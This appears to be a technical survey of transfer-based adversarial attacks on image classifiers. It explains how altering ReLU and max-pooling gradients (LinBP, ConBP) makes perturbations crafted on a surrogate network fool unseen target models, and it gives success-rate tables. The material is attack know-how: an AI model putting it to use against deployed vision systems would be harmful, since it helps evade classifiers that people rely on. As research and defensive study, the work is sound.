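# Linearized and Smoothed ReLU and Max-Pooling Gradients in Transferable Adversarial Attacks

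## How a transfer attack uses gradients, and what ReLU and max-pooling do to them

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would see little or no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. They also tested the altered images on networks that had not been used to make them. On handwritten digits, images made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with two layers of 100 units. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in the smaller network.

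This carry-over between models, called transferability, lets an attacker fool a model they cannot inspect. The attacker obtains another model for the same task, alters an image until that model misclassifies it, and submits the image to the hidden model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to train a logistic-regression model to imitate the hosted one, and then achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% (Amazon) and 88.94% (Google). Research on image classifiers usually makes the task harder by allowing no queries. The attacker's model is called the surrogate, and the hidden model is the target. The transfer success rate is the share of images perturbed using the surrogate that the target misclassifies, and the white-box success rate is the share that the surrogate itself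 misclassifies. The attacks discussed here are untargeted, which means that any wrong class counts as a success.

Nearly all such attacks rely on the surrogate's gradient, which measures how its error responds to each pixel. Several of the more successful ones deliberately calculate this gradient incorrectly. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Guo, Li and Chen ran the surrogate forward as usual but ignored some of its non-linear steps when working back from the output to the pixels. In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Wang, Tong and He replaced two such steps, ReLU and max-pooling, with smooth functions when working backward. Both teams fooled more targets than they did with the correct gradient. Researchers disagree about why, and following the disagreement requires knowing what the correct gradient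 is and how attackers use it.

### The back-end attacks

A classifier's loss, L(x, y), measures how badly the model does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. The gradient ∇L(x, y) has one entry for every pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss grows as that value rises. The attacker tries to raise the loss while keeping the change inconspicuous, so a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits how far any pixel value may move on a scale from 0 to 1. A common choice is 16/255, or about 0.063. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) went no higher in most of the experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

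The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, changing value i by vᵢ would add gᵢvᵢ to the loss, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for that value. The attacker would therefore do best by moving each value as far as the cap allows in the direction of gᵢ's sign, whatever the size of gᵢ. The total gain would be ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries. That sum has one term for each pixel value, about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. With an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow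 and colleagues raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, which has hidden layers, to 89.4%.

Real losses are not linear over the whole budget, and a gradient taken at the original image goes stale on the way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), with x₀ = x

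Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. This method is called iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the same update but can start from a random point inside the permitted range. The paper describes PGD as a general method for maximizing the loss over all allowed perturbations. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced another variant, MI-FGSM, which keeps a running total of past gradients, each scaled to the same overall size. At every step, it multiplies the old total by a fixed factor, adds the new scaled gradient, and moves by the sign of the total instead of the sign of the latest gradient. If the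 factor is zero, MI-FGSM reduces to I-FGSM.

Each of these procedures turns a vector into a perturbation and runs the same way whether or not the vector is the true gradient, so any of them can use an altered gradient. Guo and colleagues call them back-end attacks for this reason.

The choice of back-end has a large effect by itself. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an ε of 16/255 and, for the iterated untargeted attacks, ten steps. Their surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and the targets included two older designs, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. With the true gradient they obtained these success rates:

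| Back-end attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (target) | Inception-v3 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% |

I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, but it fools both targets less often than single-step FGSM. Dong and colleagues found much the same in 2017 and attributed it to overfitting. In their explanation, the iterated attack greedily climbs to a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss that other models do not share. However, whether iteration helps or hurts transfer appears to depend on the models and the data. When Guo and colleagues used a VGG-19 surrogate to attack a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, I-FGSM succeeded on the target 64.3% of the time, compared with 39.5% for FGSM.

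### Backpropagation through ReLU and max-pooling

Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which is the chain rule applied layer by layer. Take a network with three weight matrices and a ReLU after each of the first two, so that f(x) = W₃ᵀ σ(W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ x)). The function σ is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is then a product with one factor for each operation:

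∇L = W₁ M₁ W₂ M₂ W₃ · ∂L/∂f

The weights are the same for every image, but M₁ and M₂ vary with the image. Each is a diagonal matrix with one entry per hidden unit, which is 1 if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass and 0 otherwise. ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, where the convention is to use 0. The slides of Stanford's computer vision course, CS231N, present ReLU as a gate. A unit's gate is open when its entry is 1 and closed when it is 0.

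The product expands into a sum over all routes from a pixel to the output, each passing through one unit per layer. One closed gate on a route removes that route's contribution. If half the gates in each of ten layers were open, independently of one another, only about one route in a thousand would contribute. Real gates are not independent, but Guo and colleagues note that the diagonal can be very sparse in a network's later layers.

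These zeros are correct, because while a unit's input stays negative, small changes to the image leave its output at zero and so have no effect downstream through that unit. If a network's only non-linear steps are ReLUs and max-pooling, its final scores are a linear function of the image across any region where no gate flips and no pooling winner changes. Within such a region, the gradient of a score gives the exact change in that score for any change to the image. When a gate flips, the gradient jumps to a new value.

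This matters because an attack generally doesn't stay inside one linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ordinary images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as refuting Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that a network is linear around a given image. For an attacker, it means that some gates that are closed at the starting image open within the perturbation budget, and the gradient at the starting image doesn't include their effect.

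Max-pooling discards gradient in a different way. A typical pooling layer divides a feature map (the grid of numbers that a convolutional layer produces) into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. During backpropagation, that value receives the block's whole gradient and the other three receive zero. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that this sets about three quarters of the gradient's entries to zero at each such layer. In a block holding 0.90, 0.88, 0.10 and 0.20, the 0.88 receives zero gradient, just as the 0.10 does, although raising it by just over 0.02 would make it the block's output. Wang and colleagues use the term "truncation" for the loss of gradient at ReLU and max-pooling.

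### A network small enough to work by hand

In a toy example of closed gates, the input is x = (1, 1), and the network has three hidden ReLU units and one output. The attacker wants to raise the output, which takes the place of the loss.

| Hidden unit | Weights on the input | Input to ReLU | Gate | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0 | 2 |
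| 3 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Only unit 1 is open, so the output is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The gradient is the output weight times the gate times the input weights, summed over the units. Two of the three terms are zero, leaving 1 × (1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5). An attacker using FGSM would raise both inputs.

Unit 2, though, is close to opening. Lowering the first input and raising the second by a little over 0.11 each would open it, and it has the largest output weight of the three units. At the nearby point (0.85, 1.15) it is open. The hidden inputs there are 1.425, 0.07 and −0.725, the output is 1.565, and the true gradient is (1, 0.5) + 2 × (−1, 0.8) = (−1, 2.1). The first entry has changed sign, so an attacker at this point would lower the first input, while an attacker at (1, 1) would raise it. The gradient at (1, 1) doesn't show how close unit 2 is to opening, since it would still be (1, 0.5)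 if the unit's input were −200 instead of −0.2. Unit 3 is further from opening, since the first input would have to rise and the second fall by about 0.33 each. Opening it would lower the output because its output weight is negative.

The distances in this example are large compared with a budget of 0.063 because the network has only two inputs. With 150,000 inputs, tiny changes add up at a hidden unit just as they do in the loss.

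### Why a wrong gradient should not help

For a small enough step, the true gradient gives the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. When the attack limits how much each pixel can change, that direction is the sign of the gradient, and lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania define steepest descent under such a limit the same way. An attacker who replaces the zeros in M₁ and M₂ with other values loses this guarantee, seemingly without any benefit.

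In experiments, altered gradients have outperformed the true gradient. Guo and colleagues set the gates in the later part of their VGG-19 surrogate to 1 on the backward pass only, a method they named linear backpropagation (LinBP). This raised the I-FGSM success rate against the Wide ResNet from 64.3% to 91.6% at an ε of 0.03. With single-step FGSM, the altered gradient did better even on the surrogate itself, succeeding 92.5% of the time against 66.7% for the true gradient. A step of that size is evidently too large for the true gradient's small-step guarantee to hold. However, higher success on the surrogate can't fully explain better transfer. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the smoothed derivatives of the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), proposed by Wang, Tong and He in 2023, lowered MI-FGSM's white-box success rate on ResNet-50 from 99.9% to 96.2% but raised its success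 rate against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 96.9%.

There are two broad explanations for why altering the derivatives might help an attack transfer. The first is that the true gradient is noisy, varying over small changes of the input in ways that reveal little about the loss across the whole perturbation budget. Altering the derivatives would remove some of that variation and give the attacker a better search direction. The second is that the altered gradient may be closer than the true one to the target model's gradient, which would help because an attack transfers only to the extent that the two models respond alike. Researchers measure this closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and call it gradient similarity. Both explanations could be true, since reducing noise could itself bring the gradient closer to those of other models, and this makes them hard to tell apart by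 experiment.

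## The case for linearity: removing ReLU from the backward pass

Guo and colleagues developed LinBP from a 2014 claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. If this linearity also makes the examples transfer, an attacker should do better with a more linear surrogate. Guo and colleagues tested this by removing ReLUs from a surrogate altogether, and then from the backward pass only.

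### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued against the view that adversarial examples come from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In a linear model, tiny changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output, so a linear model with enough inputs has adversarial examples. This would explain why simple softmax classifiers are vulnerable too.

Engineers favour ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear behaviour makes a network easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their nearly linear range for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that this makes deep networks too linear to resist a perturbation designed for a linear model. They took the success of FGSM as evidence. They also tracked a maxout network's ten class scores on one handwritten digit as ε grew along the FGSM direction. The scores were piecewise linear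 in ε, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

Later evidence has been less supportive of the hypothesis. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, which found that FGSM directions cross many linear regions, also reports that networks trained with a defence called DiffAI are significantly less non-linear in practice than ordinary ones. If excessive linearity caused the vulnerability, the defended networks should be more non-linear. *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* lists further objections, including a finding that shallow classifiers are about as vulnerable as deep ones, even though they are closer to linear.

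Guo and colleagues knew that the hypothesis had little support from experiments on large networks. They interpreted its claim about transfer to mean that modern networks resemble linear models trained on the same data, and they tested whether an attacker could exploit this resemblance.

### A surrogate with fewer ReLUs

Their first experiment used a VGG-19 network with 93.34% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. They kept its weights but deleted every ReLU in the last two of its five convolutional blocks, which they called linear substitution (LinS). They describe the later part of the resulting network as purely linear, but it still contains max-pooling layers, which are nonlinear and which their formula for the network leaves out.

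Deleting the ReLUs made the network less accurate, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the training images and measured during fine-tuning how well its adversarial examples transferred. The table gives success rates at an ε of 0.03 against the original VGG-19 and against the Wide ResNet, one of three targets in this experiment. The last row is for LinBP.

| Source of the gradient | VGG-19, FGSM | Wide ResNet, FGSM | VGG-19, I-FGSM | Wide ResNet, I-FGSM |
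|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original surrogate | 66.7% | 39.5% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| LinS, no fine-tuning | 45.0% | 28.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% |
| LinS, best epoch | 82.3% | 55.4% | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| LinBP | 92.5% | 55.6% | 100.0% | 91.6% |

Before any fine-tuning, deleting the ReLUs improved transfer with I-FGSM, even though it made the surrogate a worse classifier, but reduced transfer with FGSM. From the first epoch of fine-tuning onward, LinS beat the original surrogate with both attacks. Transfer with I-FGSM peaked at around epoch 80, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. Guo and colleagues attribute the later decline to overfitting. A real attacker could not count on the best-epoch figures, because finding the best epoch requires measuring success on the targets. Guo and colleagues call the choice impractical and give the figures only for reference.

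Guo and colleagues also trained a network from scratch without the later ReLUs. It transferred about as well as the fully fine-tuned network and better than the original, so the benefit does not depend on inheriting the original's weights. For the network trained from scratch, though, the original VGG-19 was as hard to fool as any other target, so inheriting the weights does help there. When they instead froze the early layers and fine-tuned only the part without ReLUs, transfer again rose at first, but then fell for longer and finished below that of the original surrogate. They attribute this to the frozen network's reduced capacity to learn.

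The decline after epoch 80 and the failure of the frozen version both complicate the case for linearity. The same ReLUs are missing from the network at its best epoch, the network at its last epoch, and the frozen version, yet adversarial examples crafted on the three transfer very differently. What the remaining weights have learned clearly matters too. Guo and colleagues claim only that the experiment partially verifies the hypothesis.

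### Linear backpropagation

In LinS, each deleted ReLU makes the surrogate more linear but also tends to make it less accurate. Guo and colleagues argue that a surrogate that predicts badly has gradients unlike those of its targets. Their method LinBP therefore leaves the forward pass unchanged and ignores ReLUs only in the backward pass.

Extended from three weight matrices to n, the formula for the true gradient is

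∇L = W₁ M₁ W₂ M₂ ⋯ Mₙ₋₁ Wₙ · ∂L/∂f

where each M again holds one layer's gates. Setting all of a layer's gates to 1 turns its M into the identity matrix, which drops out of the product. If the attacker keeps the gates of the first m layers and sets all later ones to 1, the result is

∇̃L = W₁ M₁ ⋯ Wₘ Mₘ Wₘ₊₁ Wₘ₊₂ ⋯ Wₙ · ∂L/∂f

*A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives this form for LinBP in slightly different notation. The tilde marks the altered gradient, which still uses ∂L/∂f from the surrogate's actual prediction and, for the first m sets of gates, the values the image produced in the forward pass. The attacker doesn't need to retrain anything.

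The formula shows in what sense the method is linear. If m is zero, every gate is 1, and the product of all the weight matrices is a single fixed matrix with one column per class. The altered gradient is always a weighted sum of those columns. On CIFAR-10, the columns would be ten pixel patterns that are the same for every image. The image would affect only how much each pattern contributes, through the surrogate's class probabilities. These are the directions in which an attacker would perturb the input to a linear classifier whose weights were that matrix product. With a larger m, the fixed patterns belong to a hidden layer, and the unaltered gates of the earlier layers map them to pixels differently for each image.

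On the Wide ResNet, LinBP did as well as LinS at its best epoch. It was about half a percentage point behind on the other two targets, a ResNeXt (92.1% against 92.6%) and a DenseNet (89.9% against 90.4%). Changing only the backward pass therefore gives nearly all the benefit of deleting the ReLUs, without a search for when to stop training. However, LinBP is less directly connected to the hypothesis, because it leaves the surrogate as non-linear as before and changes only the vector that the attacker extracts from it.

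### The small network again

In the three-unit example from the previous section, the input was (1, 1), only unit 1 was open, and the true gradient was (1, 0.5). LinBP sets all three gates to 1:

1 × (1, 0.5) + 2 × (−1, 0.8) − 1 × (0.5, −1) = (−1.5, 3.1)

The first entry has changed sign. An attacker using the true gradient raises both inputs, and an attacker using LinBP lowers the first and raises the second. Which of them gets the higher output depends on how far they can move:

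| Change to each input | Output, following the true gradient | Output, following LinBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.65 |

With a change of 0.10, LinBP hurts the attack by lowering the output below its starting value of 1.5. Unit 2 becomes active at a change of about 0.11, and beyond 0.25 its large output weight makes LinBP more effective than the true gradient. Taking many small steps with the true gradient would not activate unit 2, because those steps raise both inputs together. This moves the unit further from activation, so the true gradient stays at (1, 0.5).

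The example also shows a weakness of LinBP, which treats every closed unit as open, however far its input is below the threshold. Unit 3 contributes (−0.5, 1) to the altered gradient, as though lowering its input would help the attacker. But the unit is already closed, so lowering its input further changes nothing. The error is harmless here because it doesn't change either sign. The weakness would matter more if unit 2's input were −200 instead of −0.2. LinBP would still return (−1.5, 3.1), and an attacker who followed it would lower the output, because unit 2 could not open within any realistic budget. This failure to account for distance from the threshold is one reason later attacks use smooth derivatives in place of a constant 1.

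### Rescaling the gradient in residual networks

VGG-19 is a plain stack of layers. Most later image classifiers, including ResNet-50, have skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output. In a simplified block, with z for the values entering and leaving, the calculation is

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ σ(Wᵢᵀ zᵢ)

The gradient therefore returns through the block along both the skip connection, which leaves it unchanged and contributes a 1, and the residual branch, which contributes Wᵢ Mᵢ Wᵢ₊₁. LinBP changes the branch's contribution to Wᵢ Wᵢ₊₁. Where most gates are closed, as they can be in the later layers, removing Mᵢ makes the branch's gradient much larger, and it far outweighs the skip connection's contribution.

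Guo and colleagues had reason to think that this would harm transfer. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the skip gradient method, which multiplies the gradient of every residual branch by a constant below 1 so that a larger share of the total gradient comes through the skip connections. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a constant of 0.5, the method raised PGD's success rate against Inception-v3 from 26.6% to 44.8%.

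LinBP accordingly uses 1 + αᵢ Wᵢ Wᵢ₊₁ for each altered block, with

αᵢ = ‖Wᵢ Mᵢ Wᵢ₊₁‖ / ‖Wᵢ Wᵢ₊₁‖

The double bars denote the size of what they enclose. If setting the gates to 1 makes a branch's gradient four times as large, αᵢ is 1/4, which restores the gradient's original size. In a block where every gate was already open, αᵢ is 1 and LinBP matches ordinary backpropagation.

When a NeurIPS reviewer asked what would happen without this rescaling factor, Guo and colleagues replied that average success on ImageNet at an ε of 0.1 dropped from 96.9% to 81.4%, compared with 63.1% for ordinary I-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues ran LinBP on a ResNet-50 and found that it depended more on rescaling at smaller budgets. At an ε of 0.05, it succeeded 73.4% of the time with rescaling and 45.8% without, compared with 38.2% for I-FGSM. At 0.03, LinBP without rescaling (31.0%) did slightly worse than I-FGSM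 (32.0%). That last difference means little, because they give the rates for each target in whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images. The effect of rescaling, however, is far too large to be sampling error.

Rescaling alone cannot explain the gain, because αᵢ is 1 whenever the ReLU gates are kept in the backward pass. When the gates are removed, rescaling preserves the new direction of the branch's gradient but undoes the growth in its size. Greater linearity therefore only partly explains why LinBP works on residual networks. The attacker has to ignore the gates and also keep the balance between the skip connection and the residual branch roughly as it was with the gates in place.

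### Results on ImageNet

For their main test, Guo and colleagues perturbed 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the targets classified correctly. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the five targets were Inception-v3, DenseNet, MobileNet-v2, PNASNet and SENet. I-FGSM ran for 300 steps of 1/255 each, by which point its success had levelled off. They compared LinBP with the skip gradient method, choosing the best of nine constants for it, and with the intermediate-level attack that Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. That attack starts from a finished adversarial example and notes the direction in which it moved the values in a chosen hidden layer. It then looks for a new perturbation that pushes those values as far as possible in the same direction. The average success rates on the five targets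 were:

| Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| Skip gradient method | 32.0% | 52.1% | 81.4% |
| Intermediate-level attack | 41.0% | 67.8% | 93.2% |
| LinBP | 46.2% | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| All three combined | 57.6% | 84.7% | 98.7% |

At an ε of 0.05, LinBP almost doubled the success rate of I-FGSM, with gains on every target. Success rose from 27.8% to 61.0% against Inception-v3, for instance, and from 51.3% to 89.2% against DenseNet. LinBP still outperformed the intermediate-level attack on an Inception model trained on adversarial examples, though the rates were much lower there (31.3% versus 25.6%).

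Guo and colleagues suggest that the intermediate-level attack may also work partly because of linearity. It discards all the layers after the chosen one, along with the softmax and the logarithm in the loss, and maximizes a linear function of the hidden values. LinBP keeps those layers but ignores their ReLUs in the backward pass. On this view, both attacks make the later half of the surrogate linear, but in different ways. Guo and colleagues left testing this idea to future work.

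Reviewers asked for a stronger back-end and another surrogate, and Guo and colleagues added both. With MI-FGSM at an ε of 16/255, LinBP raised average success from 58.7% to 87.5% with the ResNet-50 as surrogate, and from 48.4% to 81.1% with an Inception-v3. The intermediate-level attack achieved 71.2% and 75.0%, respectively. Guo and colleagues also tried LinBP with randomized back-ends and in targeted attacks. All these comparisons come from LinBP's three inventors, who also co-wrote the benchmark *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark cautions that many methods of this kind had been shown to work only with a basic back-end such as I-FGSM. Later comparisons have not always found gains as large as these.

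The single-step results fit the hypothesis less well. On ImageNet at an ε of 0.05, LinBP raised the average success of FGSM only from 36.1% to 39.5%, but raised that of I-FGSM by 37 points. FGSM is already optimal against a linear classifier, so iterating adds nothing. If LinBP worked because the surrogate and its targets were close to linear over the whole budget, a single step should have produced much more of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 the single-step gain was larger, from 55.1% to 69.8% on average, so the discrepancy's size depends on the data and the surrogate.

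### How many ReLUs to ignore

An attacker using LinBP has to decide where in the network to start. Guo and colleagues altered the last two blocks of VGG-19. In ResNet-50 they altered the last eight of the sixteen residual blocks, and only the first kind of ReLU in each. When a reviewer asked why they had stopped there, they answered that they had used the same positions as for the intermediate-level attack to keep the comparison fair. They also pointed to a plot of results at other positions. Both attacks are sensitive to the position, and at its better positions LinBP matches or beats the intermediate-level attack.

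Zhang and colleagues examined the choice more systematically. In a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, they set the gates of more and more ReLUs to 1, starting in the later part of the network, and measured the average success of I-FGSM on six targets.

| ReLUs ignored | Surrogate (VGG-19) | Average of six targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 42.2% |
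| 7 | 93% | 43.0% |
| 9 | 92% | 23.7% |
| 11 | 77% | 24.7% |
| 13 | 79% | 17.8% |
| 15 | 66% | 17.5% |

Linearizing three ReLUs in the backward pass improves transfer the most, and the benefit is gone by nine. With fifteen, the attack transfers less than half as often as it does with the true gradient. Guo and colleagues attributed a similar limit in LinS to lost accuracy, but that can't explain this one, because LinBP doesn't change the surrogate's predictions. The attack also succeeds less often on the surrogate itself, which suggests that when too many ReLUs are ignored, the altered gradient no longer gives a reliable direction for raising even the surrogate's own loss.

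If linearity helped the attack, ignoring more ReLUs in the backward pass should help too. The linearity hypothesis doesn't explain why the attack works when only the last few are ignored but collapses when earlier ones are as well. Zhang and colleagues saw no such collapse when they replaced the ReLU gates with the smooth derivative of softplus, and they concluded that linearity was the wrong explanation for LinBP's success.

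### Whether linearity was meant to explain transfer

According to the conference's meta-review, the reviewers of the paper by Guo and colleagues agreed that the experiments supported both the method and its working hypotheses. But one reviewer who recommended acceptance thought that Guo and colleagues had misread their starting point, the work of Goodfellow and colleagues. In this reviewer's reading, Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity to explain why adversarial examples exist and why one perturbation can work on many different images given to the same network. The reviewer wrote that they had explained transfer between networks by different networks learning similar functions when trained for the same task, which is "a somewhat different matter". Guo and colleagues replied only that they would discuss the related work the reviewer had mentioned.

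The 2014 paper supports the reviewer in part. Its closing summary attributes transfer between models both to their learning similar functions and to adversarial perturbations lining up closely with a model's weights. An earlier section uses linearity to explain transfer in two stages. In a nearly linear model, any large enough perturbation that points even roughly along the gradient will work, so adversarial examples fill broad regions that are likely to overlap between models. Goodfellow and colleagues then hypothesized that models often agree on the same wrong class because networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns much the same weights from different samples of the data, so the networks would share its mistakes.

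Goodfellow and colleagues tested the second stage on handwritten digits. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear until it converts scores to probabilities, and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the rate was 54.3%. The difference supports the linearity explanation, but 54.3% is still far above the roughly 11% expected from picking among the nine wrong digits at random. The RBF network and the softmax classifier agreed with each other at a similar rate, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network was partly linear too. They concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, though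 not the only one.

Guo and colleagues did not misread the paper, but the reviewer's distinction still affects what their results can show. In the 2014 account, linearity produces transfer because the networks all approximate one linear classifier and therefore share mistakes. If that is why LinBP works, ignoring the ReLUs should bring the surrogate's gradient closer to the gradients of its targets. Guo and colleagues reasoned this way about inaccurate LinS surrogates, but they reported success rates and did not measure the angle between any two models' gradients.

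The same reviewer also found LinBP plausible because the true gradient ignores ReLUs whose inputs cross zero further along the attacker's path. In their response, Guo and colleagues used this argument to explain why LinBP sometimes beats the true gradient on the surrogate itself, noting that each step of their attack is as large as 1/255. The argument, that the surrogate's gradient is a poor guide over the distance the attacker travels, would apply even if the targets were not linear.

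## The case for smoothness: softplus derivatives and surrogates with smooth activations

Zhang and colleagues proposed that continuity, rather than linearity, explains LinBP's success. ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 as a unit's input crosses zero, and they conjectured that this jump makes gradients unstable near zero and less useful for transfer. LinBP uses a constant derivative instead, which is both linear and continuous, so either property could explain the gain.

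To separate the effect of continuity from that of linearity, Zhang and colleagues needed a derivative that is continuous but not constant. They used the derivative of softplus and named the resulting attack ConBP, for continuous backpropagation. They reasoned that if ConBP performed worse than LinBP, linearity would explain at least part of LinBP's success, and if ConBP did as well or better, continuity would be enough to explain it.

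### A gate that opens gradually

Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU. For a unit with input u, it returns

softplus(u) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βu))

where β sets how sharp the bend at zero is. Its derivative is the sigmoid function:

gate(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βu))

ConBP keeps ReLU on the forward pass, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by this sigmoid value instead of ReLU's usual 0 or 1. The sigmoid approaches ReLU's 0-or-1 gate as β grows large and a constant 1/2 for every unit as β nears zero.

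| Input to the unit | ReLU gate | ConBP, β = 10 | ConBP, β = 0.5 | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 |

In the three-unit example from the earlier sections, the hidden inputs were 1.5, −0.2 and −0.5. The true gradient was (1, 0.5), and LinBP gave (−1.5, 3.1). With β = 0.5, the three gates are 0.68, 0.48 and 0.44, and ConBP gives (−0.49, 1.54). With β = 10, the gates are 1.00, 0.12 and 0.01, and ConBP gives (0.76, 0.70). FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so ConBP produces the same perturbation as LinBP at β = 0.5 and the same one as the true gradient at β = 10. The first entry of ConBP's gradient changes sign at a β of about 1.9.

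Unlike LinBP, ConBP accounts for how far an inactive unit's input is below zero. If unit 2's input were −200 instead of −0.2, its gate would be practically zero even at a β of 0.5, and ConBP would give (0.46, 0.78), which has the same signs as the true gradient. Any input below about −2.4 would also give those signs.

Research on explaining image classifiers had already shown how much β matters. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) replaces the ReLUs in a network with softplus and compares the gradient maps before and after. The maps change little when β is large, but as β gets smaller they come to resemble those from methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backward by rules other than the chain rule.

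### ConBP against LinBP

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test of altering more and more of VGG-19's ReLUs, using ConBP with β set to 0.5. The table gives I-FGSM's average success rate on the six targets, which was 37.7% with the true gradient.

| ReLUs altered | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 23.7% | 46.3% |
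| 11 | 24.7% | 46.1% |
| 13 | 17.8% | 49.8% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.6% |

ConBP performed best with fifteen ReLUs, the most that Zhang and colleagues tried, while LinBP peaked with fewer. Unlike LinBP, ConBP also fooled the surrogate every time.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The paper doesn't state a sample size, but most of its success rates are whole percentages, which suggests only about 100 images. The exceptions are the rates for the intermediate-level attack at an ε of 0.1, and their average matches the figure that Guo and colleagues had obtained from 5,000 images. With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Averaging over six targets reduces the error, but by less than if each target had been tested on different images. The results for one to seven ReLUs therefore don't show which method is better. From nine ReLUs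 onward, ConBP leads by more than 20 points, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

On a ResNet-50 surrogate, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks with and without the rescaling that LinBP applies to residual branches. The average success rates on five targets were:

| ε | I-FGSM | LinBP, no rescaling | ConBP, no rescaling | LinBP, rescaled | ConBP, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 32.0% | 31.0% | 59.6% | 56.4% | 66.4% |
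| 0.05 | 38.2% | 45.8% | 75.2% | 73.4% | 82.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.2% | 72.8% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 96.8% |

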